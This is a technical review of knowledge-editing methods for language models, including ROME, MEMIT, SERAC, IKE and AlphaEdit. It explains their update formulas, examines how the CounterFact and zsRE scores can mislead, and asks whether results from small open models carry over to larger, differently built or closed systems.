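# Whether model-editing results carry over from small open models to frontier-scale and closed systems

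## What model editing does and how its success is measured

Model editing, often called knowledge editing, means changing what a trained language model says about chosen facts without changing the rest of its behaviour. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Some of the facts a model learns in training are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining the whole model to correct a few of them is slow and expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to correct them in the finished model.

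Most of this work uses models that anyone can download, typically with between 1 and 20 billion parameters. The leading systems are far larger and often have a different internal design. Many are available only through a provider's interface (an API), which lets outsiders send text and read the output but not see the model's weights. Whether an editing result carries over from the small open models to the leading systems depends on how the edit works and on what the published success rates measure.

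### One fact and three ways to change it

Editing papers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the triple (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example to baseball. If the edit works, the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", gives the same answer to a reworded prompt, and still answers "basketball" for Magic Johnson.

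Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) generalize this in *Editing Large Language Models* by giving every edit a scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. The edited model should return the new answer inside the scope and its original answer outside it. Rewordings are clearly in scope, but it is less clear whether a question about the league Jordan played in is. The best-known methods also need a separate edit for each direction of a fact, such as "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook."

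Model-editing methods fall into three broad families. The first changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, and synthetic document finetuning trains it on many machine-written documents written as if the new claim were true. MEND uses a second network trained to predict a suitable weight change. Much of the literature concerns locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, which pick the layers thought to hold a fact and compute a change to their weights directly. AlphaEdit, a later locate-then-edit method, adds a constraint to protect the model's existing knowledge.

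The second family leaves the original weights unchanged and adds an external memory. In SERAC, as Yao and colleagues describe it, a classifier checks each question against the stored edits. If the question falls within an edit's scope, a separate model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

In-context editing, the third family, supplies the new fact in the prompt. One such method, IKE, adds worked demonstrations of how to use the fact. The edit lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by analogy with stages of human learning, but grouping them by what they change shows what access each one needs.

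### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Most of today's language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by one matrix, which typically makes it four times longer, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original length.

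*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this arithmetic is almost identical to that of a key-value memory. In this view, each column of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the input, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same formula.

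Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) based the editing method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* on a variant of this idea. They treat the whole second matrix of a feed-forward network, W, as the memory. It maps a vector k, which encodes the subject, to the product Wk, which encodes what the model associates with that subject. To find the layers involved in recalling facts, they ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on 1,000 facts that it knew. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the clean internal state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring it at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, raised the probability to 15.0% on average, and at that position the feed-forward networks contributed far more than attention did.

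This is good evidence that those layers take part in recalling the fact, but weaker evidence that the fact is stored there as an item that could be removed and replaced. Zhang and colleagues note that some researchers dispute whether feed-forward neurons "store" knowledge in any ordinary sense. The distinction matters for larger or differently built models, where recall might work differently.

### ROME: writing one fact

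The method of Meng, Bau and colleagues, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes an edit in three steps. First, it computes the key, k, by running short texts that end in the subject's name through the model and averaging the vector that enters W at the name's last token. Second, it uses gradient descent to search for the value, v, a vector that makes the model predict the new object when substituted for the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model doesn't, for example, start describing Michael Jordan as a baseball club. Third, it changes W so that k retrieves v.

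Many matrices would do that, and ROME takes the one that disturbs the existing contents least. If the columns of K are the old keys and the columns of V their values, the task is to minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k = v. This is a textbook least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The column vector Λ is the correction, proportional to the old matrix's error on the new pair. The row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how strongly the correction applies to a given input. Their product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. C is the uncentred covariance of the old keys and describes which directions they mostly point in. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 vectors collected while the model processes Wikipedia text.

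If the old keys spread evenly in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out, which leaves a simpler form:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and suppose the edit should make k = (1, 0) retrieve v = (0, 1). The error v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because that vector is at right angles to k. But it also sends the similar key (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), a change the edit was not meant to make. In general, the output for an input x changes by the error v − Wk times kᵀx / (kᵀk), so the change is proportional to the overlap between x and the edited key. If the model encodes Magic Johnson much as it encodes Michael Jordan, an edit to Jordan will also change what the model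 retrieves for Johnson.

The covariance term in the full formula is meant to limit this. Suppose that the old keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and nine copies of (0.8, 0.6), so that the last direction is heavily used. The full formula then sends (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.61, 0.79), much closer to its original position than the simple formula does. But it also sends (0, 1), which the simple formula left alone, to about (1.02, −0.02). The term therefore shifts the damage towards directions that the old keys seldom use, and how well it protects the others depends on how accurately C is estimated.

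### MEMIT: writing many facts at once

ROME handles a single fact. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together, and for that it drops the demand that every new key retrieve its value exactly. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs combined. The change to the old matrix W₀ is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − W₀K₁.

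Here the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of M₁ are their target values, so R is the error of the old weights on the new facts. C₀ is the estimated covariance of the old keys multiplied by λ, a number the editor chooses, typically about 15,000. A larger λ preserves old behaviour better but stores the new facts less accurately. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. Meng and colleagues suspect that this compromise explains why ROME's edits survive rewording somewhat better than MEMIT's when there are only a few of them.

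MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first searches for an internal state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then closes one sixth of the gap between the current state and this target by editing layer 3, one fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After editing each layer it runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters what the later ones receive.

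### What the scores count

Three scores recur throughout the literature. Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edits that take effect on the edited prompt. Generalization is the share that also hold on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, or locality, is the share of unrelated or neighbouring prompts whose answers stay the same. Papers use these names fairly consistently but measure the scores with different tests.

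The two most widely used test sets are zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE (for zero-shot relation extraction) is a set of questions and answers, and each record has a fact to insert, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact drawn at random. On zsRE, the two Meng papers require the new answer to be the model's top prediction. CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues compiled, has 21,919 records, and its new answers are always false, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes. One record changes the American footballer Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It has two paraphrases, one of which begins with an irrelevant sentence about the Indomalayan realm, and ten prompts about other linebackers, whose positions the edit should not change.

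Neighbours of this kind make CounterFact much better than zsRE at detecting spill. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, specificity fell only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but it fell from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. ROME kept CounterFact specificity at 75.4%, with efficacy at 100% and generalization at 96.4%.

CounterFact efficacy, though, is a weak test, because it counts an edit as a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose that after an edit the model gives "goaltender" a probability of 2% and "linebacker" 1%, with the other 97% spread over different words. The edit counts as a success, but the model will almost certainly write something else. A score of 99% therefore does not mean that the model will state the new fact, let alone use it. Even before any editing, GPT-2 XL gives the new, false answer the higher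 probability in 22.2% of cases.

Judging by efficacy alone can favor an editing method that breaks the model. In the MEMIT experiments, fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits achieved 99.4% efficacy, slightly above MEMIT's 98.9%. But fine-tuning also reduced the model's score for varied, non-repetitive text from 622 to 294, a result Meng and colleagues describe as "complete generation failure".

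Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much another common testing practice inflates results. Many later papers check an answer token by token while feeding the model the correct earlier tokens, and stop at the length of the correct answer, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes or decide when to stop. Averaged over six editing methods and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (one of the eighteen combinations would not run), reliability on CounterFact was 96.5% under this test. It fell to 55.7% when the model wrote its answer unaided and another language model judged it. Some edited models gave the right answer and then added text that made it wrong, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The ROME and MEMIT papers compare probabilities instead, so the drop can't be used to convert their scores into real-world ones, but it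 does show that a model can score almost perfectly on an editing test and still give mediocre answers when it writes unaided.

Getting an edited model to use the new fact is harder still. Yao and colleagues found that ROME edits to GPT-J had reliability above 99% on both test sets. But the edited model gave the new answer only 37% of the time when the question named the subject by an alias, and it was right 51% of the time when the question needed one further step of reasoning from the edited fact.

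Specificity scores can also mislead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference answers, so for most questions the model had no correct answer for an edit to preserve. The token-by-token test barely separated the two groups, scoring the model 40.6% on the questions where it agreed with the reference and 37.6% on the others. They also call the CounterFact-style comparison of two answers "overly permissive", because the model's behaviour on a neighbouring subject can change a lot before the edited answer becomes more probable than the true one. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using reference answers.

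Even so, the scores do separate the families of method. These are the results that Yao and colleagues obtained for one member of each, on GPT-J with CounterFact:

| Method | Where the edit goes | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | weights | 99.8% | 86.6% | 93.6% |
| SERAC | outside memory | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| IKE | prompt | 99.6% | 72.7% | 35.6% |

The first column is nearly constant, so it is almost uninformative. The last column shows that putting a fact in the prompt affects answers to unrelated questions. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Meng, Bau and colleagues reported a specificity of 78.9% for ROME, while Yao and colleagues reported 93.6% with the same model and test set. Meng, Bau and colleagues counted how often the true answer stayed more probable than the edited one, whereas Yao and colleagues counted how often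 the model's prediction stayed the same.

### Three gaps between the tested models and the leading systems

The most visible gap is size. ROME's main results come from models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and MEMIT's from 6 and 20 billion. Newer work does not always use larger models. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and tested only ROME on its larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In theory, size could make editing easier or harder. A wider layer lets keys lie farther apart, which should reduce spillover to other facts. But a larger model holds more facts, and may hold each in more places, which should make a local change less effective.

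Model design is a separate issue, because the formulas above assume that each layer has one feed-forward matrix that every token passes through, and that the covariance matrix can be inverted. Yao and colleagues found that ROME reached 99.3% reliability on zsRE with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, but 22.2% with the smaller OPT-13B, where the matrix has no inverse. Yang and colleagues had to leave MEND out of their Llama-3-8B tests because it did not fit the architecture. Models that depart further from the assumed design are now common. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so an editor has to determine which experts hold the fact and whether a reworded question will reach the same ones. In a model that takes images, the subject may appear in a photograph instead of being named, which leaves no final name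 token from which to read the key.

The third gap is access. ROME has to read activations inside the model to get the key, compute gradients through the model to get the value, and overwrite a weight matrix to store the pair. An ordinary API allows none of this. Some providers offer a fine-tuning API, which trains a closed model on a customer's examples without revealing the weights, and users can put a new fact in the prompt of any model that accepts text. Fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of method from ROME and MEMIT, so success with either on a closed system is no evidence that ROME or MEMIT would work there.

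Success across one gap does not imply success across another, because each tests a different assumption. If ROME worked on a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 500 billion parameters, that would show that one matrix can still carry a fact at that size, but not what happens when a router chooses among a hundred matrices. Likewise, an edit that works in a small mixture-of-experts model does not show that it would work in a large one. Access is independent of both size and architecture, since a provider can put a small dense model behind an API, while a very large model with downloadable weights can be edited with any method the hardware can run. A leading closed system may differ from GPT-J in size, architecture and access at once, so even separate successes across each gap would leave the combination untested.

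## Dense models from 160 million to 20 billion parameters: does size help?

Size is the easiest of the three gaps to test, because researchers can apply the same editing method to a small and a large dense model and compare the scores. Most direct comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and stop at 20 billion parameters. Their results conflict on whether size helps, partly because some count how many single edits take effect, while others count how many edits can be made to a model before it stops working.

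Two early editing methods worked acceptably on models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, the size used in most earlier studies, but did poorly on a larger one. Knowledge Editor uses a second network to predict the weight change, and Knowledge Neurons alters the individual neurons thought to hold a fact. When Yao and colleagues compared editing methods in 2023 on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, only 13.4% of CounterFact edits took effect with Knowledge Editor and 1.7% with Knowledge Neurons.

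### From 6 to 20 billion parameters

ROME and MEMIT did better. In 2022, Meng and colleagues also ran their MEMIT test of 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-J. MEMIT still worked, though slightly less well. Efficacy was 97.2%, against 98.9% on GPT-J, and generalization was 82.2%, against 88.6%. Specificity was 70.8%, against 73.7%, but about two points of that difference existed before any editing.

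CounterFact efficacy is a lenient test. Yao and colleagues instead required the new answer to be the model's top prediction, and they made one edit at a time, restoring the model after each. They also included OPT-13B, a model of intermediate size:

| Model | Method | zsRE reliability | zsRE generalization | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 99.2% | 94.9% | 99.8% | 86.6% |
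| GPT-J (6B) | MEMIT | 99.2% | 87.2% | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| OPT-13B | ROME | 22.2% | 6.1% | 36.9% | 2.9% |
| OPT-13B | MEMIT | 8.0% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME | 99.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | MEMIT | 77.3% | 71.4% | 87.2% | 70.3% |

Excluding OPT-13B, ROME's scores hardly change between 6 and 20 billion parameters, but MEMIT loses 22 points of reliability on zsRE and 13 on CounterFact. Yao and colleagues attribute this loss to MEMIT's matrix computations over several layers. The original MEMIT results probably show less of the loss because of the lenient test, although the two groups may also have used different settings.

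The larger model was not much better at using an edited fact either. On questions that referred to the subject by an alias, ROME's success rate rose from 37% on GPT-J to 45% on GPT-NeoX, and MEMIT's rose from 28% to 31%. On questions that needed one further step of reasoning, ROME stayed at 51% and MEMIT fell from 53% to 50%. On CounterFact, generalization with IKE, the prompting method, fell from 72.7% to 67.7%, but locality rose from 35.6% to 43.0%.

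### Why ROME and MEMIT failed on OPT-13B

The failure on OPT-13B does not fit any simple trend with size, because the model is larger than GPT-J and smaller than GPT-NeoX. Its locality scores, all above 92%, do not offset this failure, because an edit that does not take effect will usually leave other answers unchanged too.

Yao and colleagues blame the assumption that C, the covariance matrix of the old keys, is non-degenerate. The formulas use the inverse of C, which exists only if the old keys span the whole space. For example, if the only old keys in two dimensions were (1, 0) and (2, 0), C would have the rows (5, 0) and (0, 0). It would have no inverse, because it would send both (0, 1) and (0, 0) to zero.

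The gap also means that an edit to the key (1, 0) can have infinitely many equally good solutions. If no old key has a component along (0, 1), the new matrix can map that direction to anything without disturbing the old contents, so a formula for the single best solution fails. A nearly degenerate matrix is also a problem because its inverse has very large entries, which magnify small errors in the estimate of C.

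In a model the size of OPT-13B, a key has about 20,000 entries, and C is degenerate if even one of them is zero on all the sampled text. This is a plausible cause because OPT's feed-forward layers use ReLU, which sets every negative entry to exactly zero, though Yao and colleagues do not trace the problem that far. In every layer it edits, MEMIT has to invert the old covariance plus a term for the new keys. A single edit adds only one direction to that matrix, which is not enough if several are missing. Yao and colleagues also tried an approximate least-squares solution, which does not need an exact inverse, but the results were still unsatisfactory.

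On this explanation, OPT-13B failed because of how its keys are distributed, not because it has 13 billion parameters. A much larger model could pass or fail depending on how its own keys are distributed. Someone editing a model can check this in advance by computing the covariance matrix for the layers they plan to edit.

### Six Pythia models and their general ability

An edit can take effect and still damage the rest of the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured this damage in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. Training data therefore cannot explain differences between the Pythia sizes, though it could explain differences between GPT-J, OPT and GPT-NeoX.

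Li and colleagues applied CounterFact edits one after another to six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, then gave the models four general benchmarks. They conclude that larger models suffer fewer side effects. More precisely, they write that damage from ROME slows as models grow, while damage from MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT that also takes account of attention) appears independent of size. These are their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

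| Pythia model | Unedited | After 10 ROME edits | After 50 ROME edits | After 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4% | 0% | 0% | 24.7% |
| 410M | 26.1% | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| 1B | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| 2.8B | 28.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| 6.9B | 25.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 25.6% |
| 12B | 26.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 25.9% |

The ROME figures do not support the headline claim. Ten edits ruin the two smallest models and nearly ruin the two largest, while the two in the middle do best. After 50 edits, every model scores at or near zero. On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, ten edits leave all six models below 1%, including the 1-billion-parameter model that seems unharmed on MMLU.

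The MEMIT figures are flat, as Li and colleagues describe, but they are weak evidence that editing is harmless. All six unedited models score close to chance on MMLU, so they have almost no measurable knowledge to lose. On Pythia, MMLU therefore mostly measures whether a model still answers at all. A score of zero is far below chance and suggests that a model has stopped giving usable answers. In other tests, Li and colleagues found that heavily edited models returned empty strings or random characters.

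The published MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models are identical to four decimal places on every benchmark and at every number of edits, probably because of a copying error. On MMLU and BBH, the values are closer to the unedited scores of the 6.9-billion model, so the missing results are more likely those of the 2.8-billion model.

Li and colleagues tested PMET on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but not on Pythia. GPT-2 XL scored zero on MMLU after 50 edits. Llama-2-7B scored 45.7% after 1,000 edits, almost the same as its original 45.9%, but Mistral-7B fell from 62.0% after ten edits to zero after 20. With ROME, ten edits brought Pythia-6.9B's score close to zero but lowered Llama-2-7B's by less than a quarter of a point. Differences between model families at about the same size are at least as large as any effect of size within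 the Pythia family.

### GPT-J collapses before the smaller GPT-2 XL

In long series of edits, the larger model can fail first. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied CounterFact edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J until the models failed. With MEMIT, efficacy fell steeply at around 4,000 edits on GPT-2 XL but before 1,500 on GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters. At about the point where its efficacy fell, each model also abruptly lost most of its earlier edits and could no longer do ordinary language tasks.

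Gupta and colleagues attribute this to drift. A model's layers are trained to work together, and each edit moves a few of them further from their original weights while the rest stay fixed. Eventually the fixed layers can no longer use the edited layers' output. In their measurements, the distance from the original weights grew slowly, then jumped at collapse. Drift explains why there is a limit, but not why GPT-J reaches it sooner than GPT-2 XL. GPT-J is wider but has 28 layers rather than 48, and the two models were trained on different text, so parameter count is only one of several possible reasons.

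Before the collapse, the larger model did better. Gupta and colleagues tested both models on sentiment, paraphrase, inference and grammar, with 200 examples of each. With MEMIT, GPT-J kept its performance until it collapsed, whereas GPT-2 XL declined gradually and lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed. Size therefore looks helpful when judged by how well the model works after 1,000 edits, but harmful when judged by how many edits it can take.

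Li and colleagues' results with MEMIT support the same answer to the second question. GPT-2 XL had the same MMLU score after 1,000 edits as before, about 21%, while Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had both fallen to zero by 500 edits. GPT-2 XL's score was low to begin with, but the model still produced answers. Models edited with AlphaEdit can also fail after thousands of edits.

ROME shows no comparable difference between the two models. Both collapsed after about 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on which facts Gupta and colleagues had sampled. The researchers traced the collapse to single "disabling edits", which break the model even when they are the first edit made with ROME's standard code. A disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Disabling edits may also explain the erratic ROME results on Pythia, since one among the first ten would ruin a model's score,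 whatever its size.

### Two later studies reach 20 and 123 billion parameters

Later work has found a side effect that the older size comparisons could not detect, because CounterFact's specificity prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added two tests whose prompts do mention it. In the first, they ask the model for a different attribute of the subject. In the second, they state the edited fact and then ask about a neighbour. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model asked for the tower's colour in the first test may answer "New York".

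On GPT-J, a single edit was enough to cause this failure. These are the scores of Wang and colleagues, counted by whether the true answer stays more probable than the edited one:

| Test on GPT-J | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, edited subject not mentioned | 82.4% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Other attribute of the edited subject | 79.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 27.7% |
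| Neighbour, after a statement of the edit | 62.0% | 30.4% | 30.6% | 39.8% |

Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to attention. After an edit, some attention heads in the middle and upper layers attend too heavily to the last token of the edited subject's name, and the model then favors the edited answer over the right one. When they restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% on one of the new tests and by 89.6% on the other.

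Their remedy adds a penalty during editing that keeps the affected heads close to their original behaviour. It reduced the failure on five models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters and lowered edit success by only 0.19%, so the problem was still present at 20 billion. The failure also changes how the original MEMIT result should be read, because the 70.8% specificity on GPT-NeoX covers only neighbours in prompts that leave out the edited subject. On GPT-J, that kind of score stays near 80% while the other two kinds fall sharply.

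*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes models well above 20 billion parameters. The researchers applied AlphaEdit to 13 models from six families, including Llama 3 at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Mistral at 24 and 123 billion, using between 1 and 10,000 training samples. For the test, GPT-4o arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in a hierarchy from broad concepts to specific details. Four-option questions then checked the edited fact, the facts that should change with it and the facts that should not.

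Edits often spread to related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact was high in the hierarchy. Larger numbers of samples could make a model's answers contradict one another. Editing improved accuracy in the edited domain but made models less reliable on questions from outside it and on adversarial ones. Facts about history were harder to change than others. The five key findings that Luo and colleagues list concern the position of a fact, the amount of data, the subject area and the method, not the size of the model. The firmest conclusion about size from *KnowledgeSmith* is that researchers can apply a locate-then-edit method to dense models six times as large as GPT-NeoX, which leaves open whether the edits work as well in those models.

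### How far a trend up to 20 billion can be extended

The comparisons between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX rest on two models, and so does the comparison of collapse points. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that a trend exists. To see how little such a line can predict, suppose that each score changes by a fixed number of points every time the model doubles in size. Extending the lines from 6 and 20 billion parameters to a dense model with 500 billion gives these estimates:

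| Method and score | 6B | 20B | Straight line to 500B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact reliability (Yao and colleagues) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact efficacy with 10,000 edits (Meng and colleagues) | 98.9% | 97.2% | 93% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact reliability (Yao and colleagues) | 99.9% | 87.2% | 53% |
| MEMIT, zsRE reliability (Yao and colleagues) | 99.2% | 77.3% | 19% |

Extrapolating from the same two models can therefore give anything from near-perfect editing to near-total failure, depending on the method and the test. The lines are inaccurate even between their end points. At 13 billion parameters, all four are above 80%, but OPT-13B scores far below them. Pythia has more data points, but its ROME scores rise and then fall, and its MEMIT scores start and end at chance.

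The remaining gap in size is also large. Going from 20 billion parameters to 300 billion is a 15-fold increase, and going to 500 billion is a 25-fold increase, or roughly four to five doublings. By comparison, GPT-J is exactly two doublings larger than GPT-2 XL, and GPT-NeoX is less than two doublings larger than GPT-J. Pythia covers about six doublings, but most of them are below the size of GPT-J. The 123-billion-parameter model in *KnowledgeSmith* narrows the gap considerably, leaving two more doublings to 500 billion.

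Meng and colleagues changed the editing settings as well as the model size. For GPT-J, they edited six layers, gave the old keys a weight λ of 15,000 and allowed an edit to shift the model's internal state by up to three quarters of its original length. For GPT-NeoX, they edited five layers, raised λ to 20,000, lowered the limit to three tenths and estimated the covariance from half as many samples. On GPT-J, both a larger λ and fewer edited layers reduced efficacy and generalization, so some of the drop on GPT-NeoX could come from the settings. But different models may need different settings to edit well, so using identical settings would not make the comparison fair either.

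The matrix arithmetic also takes more compute as models get wider. Doubling the length of the keys quadruples the number of entries in the covariance matrix and multiplies the work of inverting it by about eight. On GPT-J, the inversion was the most compute-intensive step after MEMIT had computed its target states, and all the steps after that point took 0.9 hours for 10,000 facts on workstation hardware. An organisation that can run a model with several hundred billion parameters can handle the larger computation, so compute is a smaller obstacle than the lack of evidence about accuracy. Synthetic document finetuning avoids the inversion, so any effect of size on it must be measured separately.

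A more informative test would use one family of dense models trained on the same text and tune the editing settings separately at each size. It would draw several samples of facts, so that one edit that disables the model could not decide the result. It would also use models that score well above chance before editing, and prompts that mention the edited subject. Pythia is a family of dense models trained on the same text, and the Llama 3 models in *KnowledgeSmith* extend to 70 billion parameters, but none of the comparisons up to 20 billion parameters meets all these conditions.

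## AlphaEdit repeated on newer models and over longer series of edits

Newer dense models differ from GPT-J in design as well as size, and keeping a model up to date takes thousands of edits, more than ROME can make before the model breaks. AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method from 2024, was designed for long series of edits. Two researchers outside the original team have since repeated its experiments, added newer models and continued to 10,000 edits.

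### How AlphaEdit computes an update

MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the feed-forward matrix W only along directions in which the old keys have almost no component.

The editor first samples 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, runs them through the model and stacks their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀. These keys represent the knowledge that the edits should preserve.

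The second step is to find the unused directions. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are directions in the space of keys, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero become the columns of a matrix Û, which gives the projector

P = ÛÛᵀ, with PK₀ = 0.

Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies along the unused directions and removes the rest. For any proposed change Δ, the projected change ΔP therefore does not change the old outputs, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

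The third step is to choose the best update of this form. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, V₁ their target values and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits, Fang and colleagues minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts, the second keeps the change small and the third protects earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

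which the editor adds to W. MEMIT's formula for the same task has no P and has K₀K₀ᵀ in the bracket where AlphaEdit has the identity matrix I. In MEMIT, disturbing an old key carries a penalty, which a large enough batch of new facts can outweigh. AlphaEdit rules the disturbance out.

The two-dimensional example used for ROME shows how this limits an edit. W is again the identity matrix, and the edit should make (1, 0) retrieve (0, 1). Suppose all the preserved keys lie along (0.8, 0.6). The only unused direction is then (0.6, −0.8), and P has the rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). After the edit, (0.8, 0.6) still retrieves itself exactly. But (1, 0) retrieves about (0.74, 0.26), only about a quarter of the way to its target, because most of that key lies along the protected direction. Giving less weight to I moves the edit closer to its target but does more damage to keys outside the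 sample. As that weight approaches zero, (1, 0) comes to retrieve (0, 1), but (0, 1), which the edit was not meant to change, comes to retrieve (1.33, −0.33). A new key that lay entirely along (0.8, 0.6) could not be edited at all.

The identity matrix also makes the bracketed matrix in AlphaEdit's formula invertible, even when the old keys don't span every direction. ROME and MEMIT probably failed on OPT-13B because the matrix they needed to invert had no inverse.

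### What the guarantee covers

The proof shows that the edited matrix returns the same output as before for the sampled keys and every linear combination of them. It does not guarantee this for a fact whose key is not such a combination, even if the model reliably produced that fact before the edit.

The protection is approximate even for the sampled keys. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries, and 100,000 sampled keys would normally leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. A higher cut-off would make more directions available for edits but protect old knowledge less.

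The proof also assumes that the editing code reads the keys at the right token and from the right matrix. If it reads them elsewhere, P protects directions that have little to do with the facts in question. The editor computes P only once, from a sample taken before the first edit, so we can infer little from the proof about how the method behaves as thousands of edits accumulate in Kₚ.

Even in the original results, AlphaEdit's proof did not ensure ordinary specificity. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100, specificity fell from 89.48% to 67.88%. That was much better than MEMIT's 51.56%, but about a fifth of the neighbouring prompts still switched to the wrong answer.

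In the same experiments, the results of an older method, MEMIT, carried over poorly to a newer model of similar size. After 2,000 edits, MEMIT's efficacy was 98.55% on GPT-J but 65.65% on Llama3-8B, where AlphaEdit reached 98.90%.

### The reproduction of June 2026

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the published code on the three original models, again with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and reproduced the main scores. On CounterFact, Llama3-8B had 99.25% efficacy and 93.40% generalization, and its specificity fell from 89.48% to 68.96%. The results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also matched the original ones to within about a point. On zsRE, efficacy was between 93% and 99.6% on the three models.

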